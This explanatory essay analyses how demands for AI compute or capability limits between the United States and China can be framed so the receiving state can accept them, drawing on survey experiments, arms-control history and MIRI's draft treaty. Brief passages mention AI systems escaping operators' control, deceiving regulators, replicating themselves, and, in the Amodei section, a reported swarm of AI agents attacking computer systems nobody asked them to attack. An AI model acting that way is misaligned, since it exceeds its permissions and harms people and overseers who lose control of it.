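# How demands for AI limits can be structured so that a rival state can accept them without appearing to give in

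## Why agreeing to an AI limit can look like surrender

An AI limit is a rule that caps how powerful an AI system a country's developers may build, or how much computing power they may use to build it. The argument for such limits is that a model that helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or one that escapes its operators' control, threatens people far from the country that trained it. When one state asks a rival to accept a limit and backs the request with pressure or a reward, it makes a compliance demand. The United States and China matter most because they have the strongest models and, between them, most of the world's AI chips.

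A government that agrees to a rival's demand for AI limits gives up some capability. It may also appear to have given in to pressure, and that appearance can prevent a deal the government would otherwise want.

### What a limit would restrict

Engineers measure the computing power, or compute, used to train an AI model in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies to a training run, such as a requirement to report it, a requirement to open it to inspectors, or a ban. The level of the threshold determines which developers are affected. The research group Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that the American company xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that China's Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, roughly a thirtieth as much. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would have blocked Grok 4 but not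 Qwen3-Max.

A capability limit instead names things that a model must not be able to do. Scientists from both countries have drafted a few at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are unofficial meetings. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites two of these "red lines", which prohibit systems that replicate themselves autonomously and systems that deceive regulators. Such rules target the danger more directly, but they are probably harder to check, because an inspector has to test the model itself, whereas a very large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders have some chance of counting.

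### Chip export controls and the charge of containment

The United States already restricts Chinese AI without China's agreement. Its export controls ban or require a license for selling advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China and some other states. The controls began in 2020 under the first Trump administration, and Siddiqui and colleagues count four expansions under the Biden administration.

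The effect on China's own chipmaking may matter more than the effect on its chip purchases. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at a process equivalent to 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. SMIC now fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor.

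The controls have gaps, and Washington has at times loosened them on purpose, as with the H20 and H200 chips. A Chinese company barred from buying a top Nvidia processor could still legally rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. It restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is meant to stop China from using American AI indirectly, according to the headline of Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

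Beijing calls all this containment, the Cold War term for the American policy of hemming in the Soviet Union. The charge has some basis, because the controls bind only one side, Washington alone decides when to tighten them, and they slow a whole industry, including drug discovery as well as weapons. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a 2024 commentary by Arcesati and Creemers on translated Chinese texts, discusses two academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who regard AI leadership as a tool the United States uses to maintain its hegemony. Arcesati adds that such views became more common in China after the chip restrictions began.

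Huang and Yao are scholars and do not speak for the government. But a Chinese official who suspects that talk of safety is a cover for holding China back can find support in American writing too. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington should close every loophole in the chip controls, so that the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and hold safety talks at the same time. He also expects Beijing to treat any agreed limit on its AI as a form of arms control, which it distrusts. Because the government proposing safety limits also runs the chip controls, Beijing can easily read the proposals as an extension of those controls.

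### How far apart the two countries are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ, partly because they measure different things. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were unpublished, which makes it harder for a developer to train towards them. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

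Other estimates of the gap in months are close to CAISI's. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, between 2023 and the end of 2025. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months.

Estimates in percentages make the gap look smaller, and shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed in performance by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Estimates in percentages and in months can both be right. When the best models approach full marks on a test, the difference in scores has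 to shrink, even if the follower still needs eight months to reach the leader's present level.

The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which fits Wang's statement that America has roughly seven times China's capacity. The gap in production is larger still. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make chips equal to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 processor used as the standard unit of comparison. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which will equal about 23 million H100s. China has more compute than its own factories could supply because it has also bought and smuggled foreign chips. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of its total compute through the end of 2025, though Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 290,000 to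 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

China's AI models are close behind America's, but it has much less capacity to make them. A high compute threshold would therefore restrict American companies immediately. It might have little effect on China this year, since few Chinese developers could reach it, but it would block the route by which China hopes to catch up.

### The material cost and the political cost

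The material loss from observing a limit is the economic, military or scientific capability a state gives up, and it would occur even if nobody outside the two governments knew of the agreement. The political loss comes from the government being seen to yield, and it depends almost entirely on who is watching.

If a government agrees to an AI limit, domestic opponents can use its own words to accuse it of selling out. Xi Jinping has described the AI revolution as a chance for China to "overtake on the curve", meaning to surpass the countries now ahead. American officials have committed themselves just as firmly. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). One guest on that episode, the former White House official R. David Edelman,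 thought that talk of a race in the United States mostly served to justify policy after the fact. If he is right, Washington could drop it more easily than Beijing could, although opponents could still replay Burgum's remark.

Accepting a limit can also weaken a government's standing abroad. China presents itself to developing countries as a source of AI that does not depend on American goodwill, and in September 2025 it used the United Nations meetings in New York to launch an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative". It would lose some of that appeal if it accepted a limit drafted in Washington. The United States has allies who buy its technology and count on its lead, and they might doubt that lead if it appeared to back down.

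A state that gives way once may also teach its rival that pressure works, and so invite further demands. Keeping the concession secret does not help much, because the rival knows what happened. The nearest evidence that Beijing thinks this way is McGuire's report that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also hold that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union's strategic position and contributed to its decline. This evidence is second-hand, McGuire argues for more pressure on China, and military strategists do not set party policy. The Soviet concessions also involved real weapons, so the example does not separate the harm of losing them from the harm of giving way. Still, a leadership that had absorbed the Soviet lesson would consider what demands might follow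 even a modest AI limit.

### When a state accepts

A simple condition puts these pieces together. A state accepts a limit if

B + R − M − P ≥ N

B is the safety benefit the state expects from the agreement, R is any reward, M is the material loss and P is the political loss. N is the value of refusing, excluding the capability the state would keep, which is already included in M. N is zero if nothing happens after a refusal and negative if the rival retaliates.

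Beijing would get some safety benefit from a limit. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines a risk framework that China's main AI standards body released in September 2025. The framework warns that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and it proposes "circuit breakers" against loss of human control. But it is non-binding, addresses mainly a domestic audience and does not prepare for an international agreement, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives development more weight than risk. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order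 on AI, is no longer in force.

The numbers in the table are invented and have no unit. They show how the terms trade against each other.

| Case | B | R | M | P | N | B + R − M − P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | −1 | Refuses |
| Lower political cost | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Accepts |
| Higher material cost, no political cost | 8 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Refuses |
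| Private threat | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | −3 | −1 | Accepts |
| Public threat | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | −3 | −4 | Refuses |

In the starting case, the state would gain from accepting the limit if there were no political cost, because the benefit and reward total 10 and the material cost is 6. It refuses because yielding adds a political cost of 5. The state can accept when P ≤ B + R − M − N, which here means a political cost of at most 4. A demand that lowered P from 5 to 4 would be just enough, and lowering it to 2 would leave a margin. When the material cost is 12, the maximum P falls to −2. Changing the wording or the inspectors cannot lower P that far, so the state would accept only with a smaller limit, a larger reward or a worse alternative to agreement.

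The last two rows concern threats. A threat lowers N, so a state that would otherwise refuse may give in. But if the threat is public, agreeing looks more like surrender and P rises, in this example by enough to cancel the effect. McGuire's "maximum pressure" has this problem because new export controls are public by nature, and he says little about how much it would hurt Beijing to be seen giving in to them.

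The condition also applies to Washington. McGuire himself predicts that if China faced a wide and growing gap, it would come to want negotiations that put even modest constraints on American AI. The United States would then be asked to accept a limit. It would have a lot to give up materially, because its training runs are larger, and its president would have to explain the decision to a public that has heard for years about a race. Vice President JD Vance has said that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future.

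Five features of a demand may lower P for any state that receives it. A reciprocal limit also binds the proposer, so the government that agrees can point to what its rival gave up. Separately worded announcements let each government publish the shared commitment in its own words, without signing anyone else's text. Inspection by a neutral or joint body lets a state avoid opening its data centres to officials who answer to its adversary. Phased relief lifts chip export controls in steps, each tied to a step of compliance, which adds to R and gives the government something to show at home. If both states help run the agreement, for example by chairing its meetings or staffing its technical office, each can say it helped write the rules it follows.

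## What survey experiments show about making a concession acceptable

Political scientists can use survey experiments to measure part of the political damage a leader suffers by backing down. Every respondent reads the same short story about a leader in a dispute, except for one sentence. Some read only that the leader backed down, while others read that he did so after, say, the United Nations offered to mediate. Everyone then rates the leader. Because researchers assign the versions at random, any sizeable difference in approval between the groups probably comes from the difference in wording. Much of this research concerns audience costs, meaning the support a leader loses by threatening to fight and then not fighting.

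The experiments below deal with islands, invasions and tariffs, not AI. They provide evidence about which kinds of justification work and on whom, but applying that evidence to AI limits requires judgement.

### Justifications that worked in China

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports the experiment closest to Beijing's position. In 2015, Quek and Johnston presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and measured support for a leader who made concessions. They compared this baseline with five versions in which the leader pledged economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's "peaceful identity", cited the cost of conflict to China's development, accepted UN mediation, or backed down in the face of American military threats. Approval was higher than the baseline in every version except the one with American threats, where it was lower, especially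 among nationalists and hawks.

The sanctions result suggests that a leader does better if he replaces the policy he gives up with another one. A government that accepted a compute threshold could announce on the same day more money for chip factories, or for uses of AI that need only small models. The appeal to a peaceful identity instead lets the leader describe the concession as something the country already believed in. Beijing could present a limit meant to keep AI under human control as Chinese policy, since its own risk framework already calls for "circuit breakers".

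The argument about development applies poorly to AI limits. Backing down in a territorial crisis protects the economy from a war, whereas accepting an AI limit slows development. A Chinese leader could use the argument only if the agreement gave China something in return, such as access to chips.

What a government has said publicly also affects how easily it can concede. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it didn't carry out. Beijing could therefore probably denounce American pressure in general terms and still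 sign an agreement, whereas an explicit vow never to accept a cap on training runs would be hard to reverse. American negotiators may do best not to contest loud but vague protests. China's record in real crises looks similar. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that over three decades China has tended to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when it risked a major conflict.

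Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government justified restraint by promising later success, and when it emphasised a shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers. Both arguments would be awkward in an AI agreement. Promising later success might satisfy a Chinese nationalist, but it would also confirm the fears of any American who thinks Beijing is signing in order to catch up.

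### What the other side can do

In those experiments, the conceding government explains its own concession. A state that demands compliance also needs to know whether it can make the concession easier from outside. A leader who makes a public threat "ties his hands" because backing down becomes harder. *Untying Hands* (Quek, 2022) asks whether the opponent can make it easier again.

The American version of the experiment had 1,531 respondents. They read that a country had invaded its neighbour and that the US president had promised to push the invaders out but then sent no troops. One group read nothing else. Each of the other five groups read one extra sentence, from the invader, the UN Secretary-General or military experts. Respondents then said how much they approved of how the president handled the situation and whether he had improved or damaged America's reputation.

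The appendix to *Untying Hands* reports the results as coefficients from an ordered logit, a regression for answers on a ranked scale. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the extra sentence multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer. The approval coefficient for the invader's statement that outsiders should not be involved is 0.697, so adding that statement multiplied those odds by about 2.01 (e^0.697).

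| Extra sentence | Odds of a more approving answer | Odds of a better view of America's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Invader threatens to make intervention very costly | × 1.59 | × 1.54 |
| Invader promises to cooperate on regional stability after the war | × 1.63 | × 1.63 |
| Invader says the conflict is between the two countries and outsiders should not be involved | × 2.01 | × 1.33 |
| UN Secretary-General calls unilateral intervention inappropriate | × 1.73 | × 1.70 |
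| Military experts say intervention would be very costly | × 1.67 | × 1.37 |

Suppose, as an invented baseline, that 30% of people approve of the president when they read no extra sentence. Their odds of approving are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Doubling those odds to 0.86 would raise approval to 46%. The UN statement would raise it to 43% and the invader's threat to 41%. These gains are useful, but most people in this example still do not approve.

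All five sentences raised approval, but the differences between them are small compared with the margin of error, so their ranking means little. The gap between the two columns for the "outsiders" sentence is more interesting. That sentence raised approval the most but helped reputation the least, and its effect on reputation is weak and loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for respondents' race. People may accept that a fight was none of their country's business and still feel that the country looks worse for promising to join it.

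The promise of cooperation is probably the most relevant sentence for an AI demand, because the state making the demand can offer one without giving up much. Phased relief has to solve the separate problem of getting the other government to believe the promise.

Being a Republican multiplied the odds of a better view of America's reputation by about 2.2, a larger effect than any of the five sentences had. The story did not name the president, but the questionnaire asked about travel in 2019, when a Republican was in the White House, so many respondents may have been defending or blaming the sitting president. An American president who accepted an AI limit could expect opinion to divide by party in the same way, whatever reason he gave.

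### Threats

An invader's threat made Americans more forgiving of a president who backed down from a promise to rescue a third country, while American threats made Chinese respondents less forgiving of their own leader for making concessions in a dispute involving China. These results need not conflict, because the threat gave the president a respectable reason to be prudent, whereas the Chinese leader was conceding under pressure from his country's main rival. A demand that China limit its AI is much more like the Chinese case.

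There is evidence that pressure can harden American opinion too, much as it did among the Chinese respondents. Peace Science Digest summarises an experiment in which 1,761 respondents in the United States, divided into five groups, read about incidents between American and Chinese military planes or about a weather accident. In some versions, an American pilot died. The researchers then asked how firmly the United States should stand in the dispute over military access to the East and South China Seas. They found evidence of provocation, in which an act that makes a dispute more damaging also makes people more determined to continue it.

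*Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* provides a counterexample to the idea that pressure always backfires. Western military measures in response to Russia's invasion reduced Chinese support for an outright invasion of Taiwan, though they made almost no difference to support for milder military coercion. Western economic penalties on Russia had little effect. However, respondents were watching another country face consequences and deciding whether China should start a war, not whether to approve of a leader who had given in. China is already building AI, and it is probably easier to turn people against something their country has not begun than to make them approve of stopping something it is already doing.

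The economic result is also discouraging for the "maximum pressure" that McGuire recommends, since chip export controls are an economic measure. The controls may still change Chinese leaders' calculations, but little in these experiments suggests that they would make the Chinese public more willing to accept a deal.

### When both publics are listening

Quek and Koo's *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024) reports an experiment on the trade war between the United States and China, a subject closer to technology. They tested "win frames", which a government uses to present backing down to its public as a victory. Some frames gave people a sense of winning and made de-escalation less damaging to the Chinese government's standing with its public. But when the United States used the same frames, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even when the United States was the one that had backed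 down.

An American president who tells voters that he forced China to accept a compute threshold may make it politically harder for Beijing to comply, even after the two sides have settled the terms. A government that wants its rival to comply therefore has to limit its own boasting, which is a political disadvantage because it also has to justify the agreement at home.

Whether people feel their country has won also depends on how much the other country gains. Quek and Yeung, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), found that when both countries gain from trade, people want their own country to gain more. That concern faded when the other country was losing. People are likewise apt to compare gains when a safety agreement benefits both sides, so "everyone gains" may be less persuasive than negotiators hope.

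Foreign governments are a harder audience than the public at home. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Quek, Kohama and Tago, 2024) reports experiments on how Japanese respondents judged a leader who backed down in a real dispute between China and Japan. Strategies that reduced the political damage to the leader at home also reduced the damage that the public there saw to the country's reputation, but they generally did not reduce the damage to its reputation abroad. The reputation column in the American table has the same limit, because it records only what Americans believed about their country's standing.

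The political cost P has two parts, P_home and P_abroad, which add up to P. In the starting case of the previous section, P is 5 and the state accepts if P is at most 4. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good justification halves P_home and leaves P_abroad unchanged. If P_home is 3 and P_abroad is 2, P falls to 3.5 and the state accepts. If P_home is 1 and P_abroad is 4, P falls only to 4.5 and the state still refuses. A better justification to its own citizens therefore does little to help a government that mainly fears what its rival will demand next.

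### What people want in return

Chinese opinion is less opposed to compromise than talk of nationalism suggests. A Chinese poll reported in The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) found that 57% would accept a negotiated compromise in maritime disputes and 61% would accept UN arbitration. People born after 1990 were slightly more likely than older people to see the island dispute with Japan as a continuation of the "Century of Humiliation", the period of foreign domination that began in the nineteenth century, but less likely to favour sending in the military. In China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), respondents considered hypothetical proposals for China to back down on claims in the South China Sea. A plurality supported negotiation if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States, so they were willing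 to trade for a change in the American position.

The content of a deal mattered in Taiwan too. *Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible?*, published in India's World, describes an experiment on possible agreements with Beijing. Agreements could win majority support if China made meaningful concessions and Taiwan only limited ones. Respondents put the chance of a Chinese attack at about 30% if Taiwan accepted an agreement and 45% if it rejected one. Even so, a sizeable minority rejected the most favourable deals. Chinese promises did little to ease doubts about Beijing's long-term intentions, partly because of what had happened in Hong Kong.

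Taiwan's survival is at stake, so resistance there is probably stronger than any an AI limit would meet. But the minority who refused are a warning to governments that the right wording may not persuade everyone. The Taiwanese majority appeared when the terms improved, and a justification doesn't change the terms, so it may not win the same support.

In *Harnessing the Masses*, a Yale dissertation with survey experiments on the outcomes of trade-war bargaining, Chinese citizens weighed both their country's reputation for resolve and the economic consequences, and their support for the government was conditional. Public backing for a hard line can shrink when it becomes expensive, which leaves leaders some room to settle.

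### From islands to AI limits

Most people have an opinion about whether their country should give up an island, but far fewer have one about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. This could make an AI limit easier to accept than these experiments imply, because a technical rule may attract little public attention. But people could also depend on whoever explains the rule first, who may oppose the deal.

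The type of concession or broken promise also matters. *To War or Not to War* (2025), a study of the same island dispute from the Japanese side, starts from the expectation that a leader faces a stronger backlash for backing down after the country has lost territory than in other kinds of crisis. By the same reasoning, a ban on future training runs should be easier to defend than an order to switch off a model that people already use. In *Reneging on Alliances* (2023), Quek, Souva and Xu found that sidestepping strategies that protect a leader who abandons a public threat did not work for a leader who abandons an ally.

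Another difference is that the American respondents rated the president right after reading a few sentences, while an AI limit would have to last for years. Every inspection or delayed chip licence would give its opponents a new chance to attack it, so a justification that wins approval at signing could lose its appeal long before the limit expires.

Explaining the fears behind an American demand might also do little to soften it. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another. Bell and Quek, in *How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?* (2025), ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. Reminding people that both states face this problem did not readily reduce their sense of threat, and neither did reminding them of economic ties. In related experiments, Brutger, Kertzer and Quek (2024) found that asking people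 to take the other side's perspective can backfire when they feel their identity or goals are threatened.

The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* sets out two views on whether Chinese public opinion constrains Beijing. One is that popular nationalism drives policy and leaders look for choices with broad support, and the other is that the propaganda authorities use public opinion as an instrument. Weiss's testimony to a US congressional commission offers evidence for the second view, recounting how China repeatedly stifled nationalist protest when demonstrations would have endangered its diplomacy. If Beijing can do that for an AI agreement, P_home is smaller than the experiments suggest. But officials who can suppress protest would presumably still prefer not to have to, and Quek and Johnston make their conclusion conditional on public opinion being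 a constraint.

Respondents in China may also hide their views. As an article in the China Leadership Monitor points out, people who answer an online survey never know who the researchers are or whether the government can see their replies. This is a bigger problem for polls than for experiments, because if everyone overstates their approval of the leader by the same amount, the difference between two randomly chosen groups stays the same. But the difference will be distorted if people's caution depends on the story they are given, for instance if they feel freer to criticise a leader who has yielded to Washington.

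The people whose opinion matters most in Beijing are unlikely to be typical respondents. Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites and found that attitudes were generally more hawkish than dovish, with internet users and elites more hawkish still. Quek and Chan, in *Managing Nationalism* (2024), found that the Chinese government's methods of persuasion made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though the methods did not always change how people felt. They worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens noticed that the government was trying to persuade them. If party and military elites resemble the hawks in these samples, justifications will probably be less effective with them than with the public, and the penalty for yielding to an American threat will be larger.

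## Limits that bind both sides

Presenting a limit as mutual safety rather than containment can make it politically easier for a rival to accept. Washington would say that both countries face the same danger from systems nobody can control, so both will stop short of building them. A Chinese official who signed could then say that China had joined a safety agreement rather than obeyed an order.

An American government bent on containing China would also talk of mutual safety, so such talk should hardly change what Beijing believes about American motives. A ceiling on America's own training runs would be a major sacrifice, and a government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would rarely offer one.

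As a hypothetical example, suppose Beijing sees a 30% chance that Washington sincerely wants safety rather than to contain China. A speech about mutual safety would leave that estimate at 30%, because either kind of government would give it. But if a sincere government would accept a ceiling on itself 80% of the time, and one seeking containment only 10% of the time, such an offer should raise Beijing's estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77%. An offer that limited only China would lower the estimate.

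A reciprocal limit can therefore lower P for the state that receives the demand, but it raises M for the proposer.

### A draft that gives up the American lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, has written a full draft of a reciprocal limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

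The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside monitored sites. People could keep using today's models. The draft also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra compute.

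An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring is therefore nearly useless for a run banned at that threshold. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so the lower threshold is much easier to evade.

MIRI's ban would have blocked Grok 4, which used roughly 500 times the permitted training compute, and Qwen3-Max, which used about 15 times. It would also have blocked DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Leading developers in both the United States and China would have to stop training at this scale.

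Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also expect it to sacrifice useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. These admissions make the draft more believable as a safety measure but much harder to sell in Washington. Scher and colleagues accept such a large M because they think B is even larger. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to accept the agreement, even if it treats both countries fairly.

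A Chinese negotiator could still object to it. American companies would keep their existing, better models and far more chips to run them on, but they could no longer use those extra chips to build a much better model.

### Three rules that could all be called equal

Suppose state A can do 100 units of computing a year and state B can do 20. These numbers are invented, and the real American advantage is larger, at about seven to one. The two states consider three limits on the total computing each may do.

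| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A gives up | B gives up | Ratio left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 (90%) | 10 (50%) | 1:1 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | Future growth | Future growth | 5:1 |
| 50% cut for each | 50 | 10 | 50 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 5:1 |

Each rule binds both states, and a diplomat could defend any of them as equal. Only the ceiling removes A's lead, and it requires A to give up nine times as much as B. The 50% cut still leaves A with five times as much computing as B, though it looks generous because A gives up 50 units to B's 10 and the gap between them shrinks from 80 units to 40. The cut helps if B is worried that a runaway system might emerge somewhere, because it halves the largest possible training run. But if B is worried about A, it has given up half its capacity and is proportionally just as far behind.

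How much each side loses under the freeze depends on what would have happened without it. If A's computing doubled every year and B's tripled, B would overtake A in the fourth year, with 1,620 units to A's 1,600. The freeze would prevent that, even though B gives up nothing on the day it signs. If A were growing faster than B, the freeze would keep B from falling further behind.

China may now be in the second position, because it lags even further behind in making chips than in the compute it already has. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia sells to many countries and China also gets foreign chips. Still, a freeze might harm China less over the next few years than its government would assume. Beijing would probably refuse anyway if it expected its chip industry to catch up later, and it presumably does, since its leaders talk of "overtaking on the curve."

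A cap on each training run works differently from a cap on total compute. If the limit of 10 units applied only to single runs, A could carry out ten of the largest permitted runs each year and B could carry out two. Their biggest models would be about the same size, but A could try five times as many ideas, keep the best result, and serve many more users. Although the rule would be formally equal, it would preserve much of A's lead.

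MIRI's draft mainly uses per-run caps. Its thresholds do not limit how many chips a country may own inside monitored sites. The restrictions on research reduce the advantage this gives A, because they would forbid some of the experiments A would use its spare runs for. A cap on total compute would address the imbalance more directly, but it would also limit the use of existing models in hospitals and offices, so both states would give up more in material terms.

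### The Washington Naval Treaty

The great naval powers faced a similar choice between parity and a ratio in 1921, when the United States, Britain and Japan were all building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that admirals expected to decide a war at sea. At the opening of a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 of these ships, including those still under construction. He began with a costly public offer to scrap 30 American ships, before asking anything of the other countries.

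The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each. As with the 50% cut, the strongest party could destroy the most ships and still remain ahead.

Japan's negotiators had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. A ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific helped make this acceptable. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan accepted the same restriction on several of its outlying islands, including Taiwan. A fleet fights badly when the nearest dockyard is thousands of miles away. Without strong bases near Japan, the Americans could use less of their advantage there, so 60% of the tonnage gave Japan more security than the ratio alone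 would have.

The fortifications ban was only part of why Japan agreed. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, believed Japan could not afford a shipbuilding race against a much richer country. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions and knew Japan would settle for 60% if pressed. The treaty is good evidence that a weaker state will accept an unequal limit when another term addresses its main military fear, but it does not show that such a term would have been enough without these other pressures.

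The dispute inside the Japanese navy began before the delegates left Washington. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, regarded 70% as the minimum for defending Japan and the lower figure as a mark of inferiority. Officers gradually divided into a "treaty faction" and a "fleet faction". A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan about 70% in several classes of smaller ship but only 60% in heavy cruisers, and the naval general staff protested fiercely. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, was shot by a nationalist that November and died the following year.

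By 1934 the fleet faction had won. Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the main navies, the equal ceiling from the example, and the Americans and British refused. In December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio was not the only cause. The Japanese army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and a government set on expansion might have abandoned even a treaty that gave it full parity. But 5:5:3 was easy to remember and resent, and the treaty's opponents used it as a slogan for more than a decade.

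An AI agreement that published a ratio of total compute would carry the same risk. A per-run cap looks more equal because the number is the same for everyone, and the inequality lies in how many runs each side can afford. But such a cap can leave a loophole. The naval treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons without limiting how many cruisers a country could build, so navies competed to build cruisers right at the limit.

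### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

A September 2026 call to slow AI development shows how appeals to shared safety can fare when they come with one-sided terms. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

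He gave two reasons. Progress had sped up since about the summer, mostly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He did not want training to stop, but thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make their models safe.

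The plan has three steps. In the first, AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei added that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

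In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei thought these measures could slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Yet he acknowledged that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

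These positions fit together from an American point of view. If American companies slow down while a rival is close behind, the rival may pass them, and Amodei believes a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. A wider lead would give American companies room to slow down. The plan would also restrict them before China was asked to do anything. From Beijing's point of view, however, those restrictions protect an American lead, while China would lose access to chips now in return for talks that may come later.

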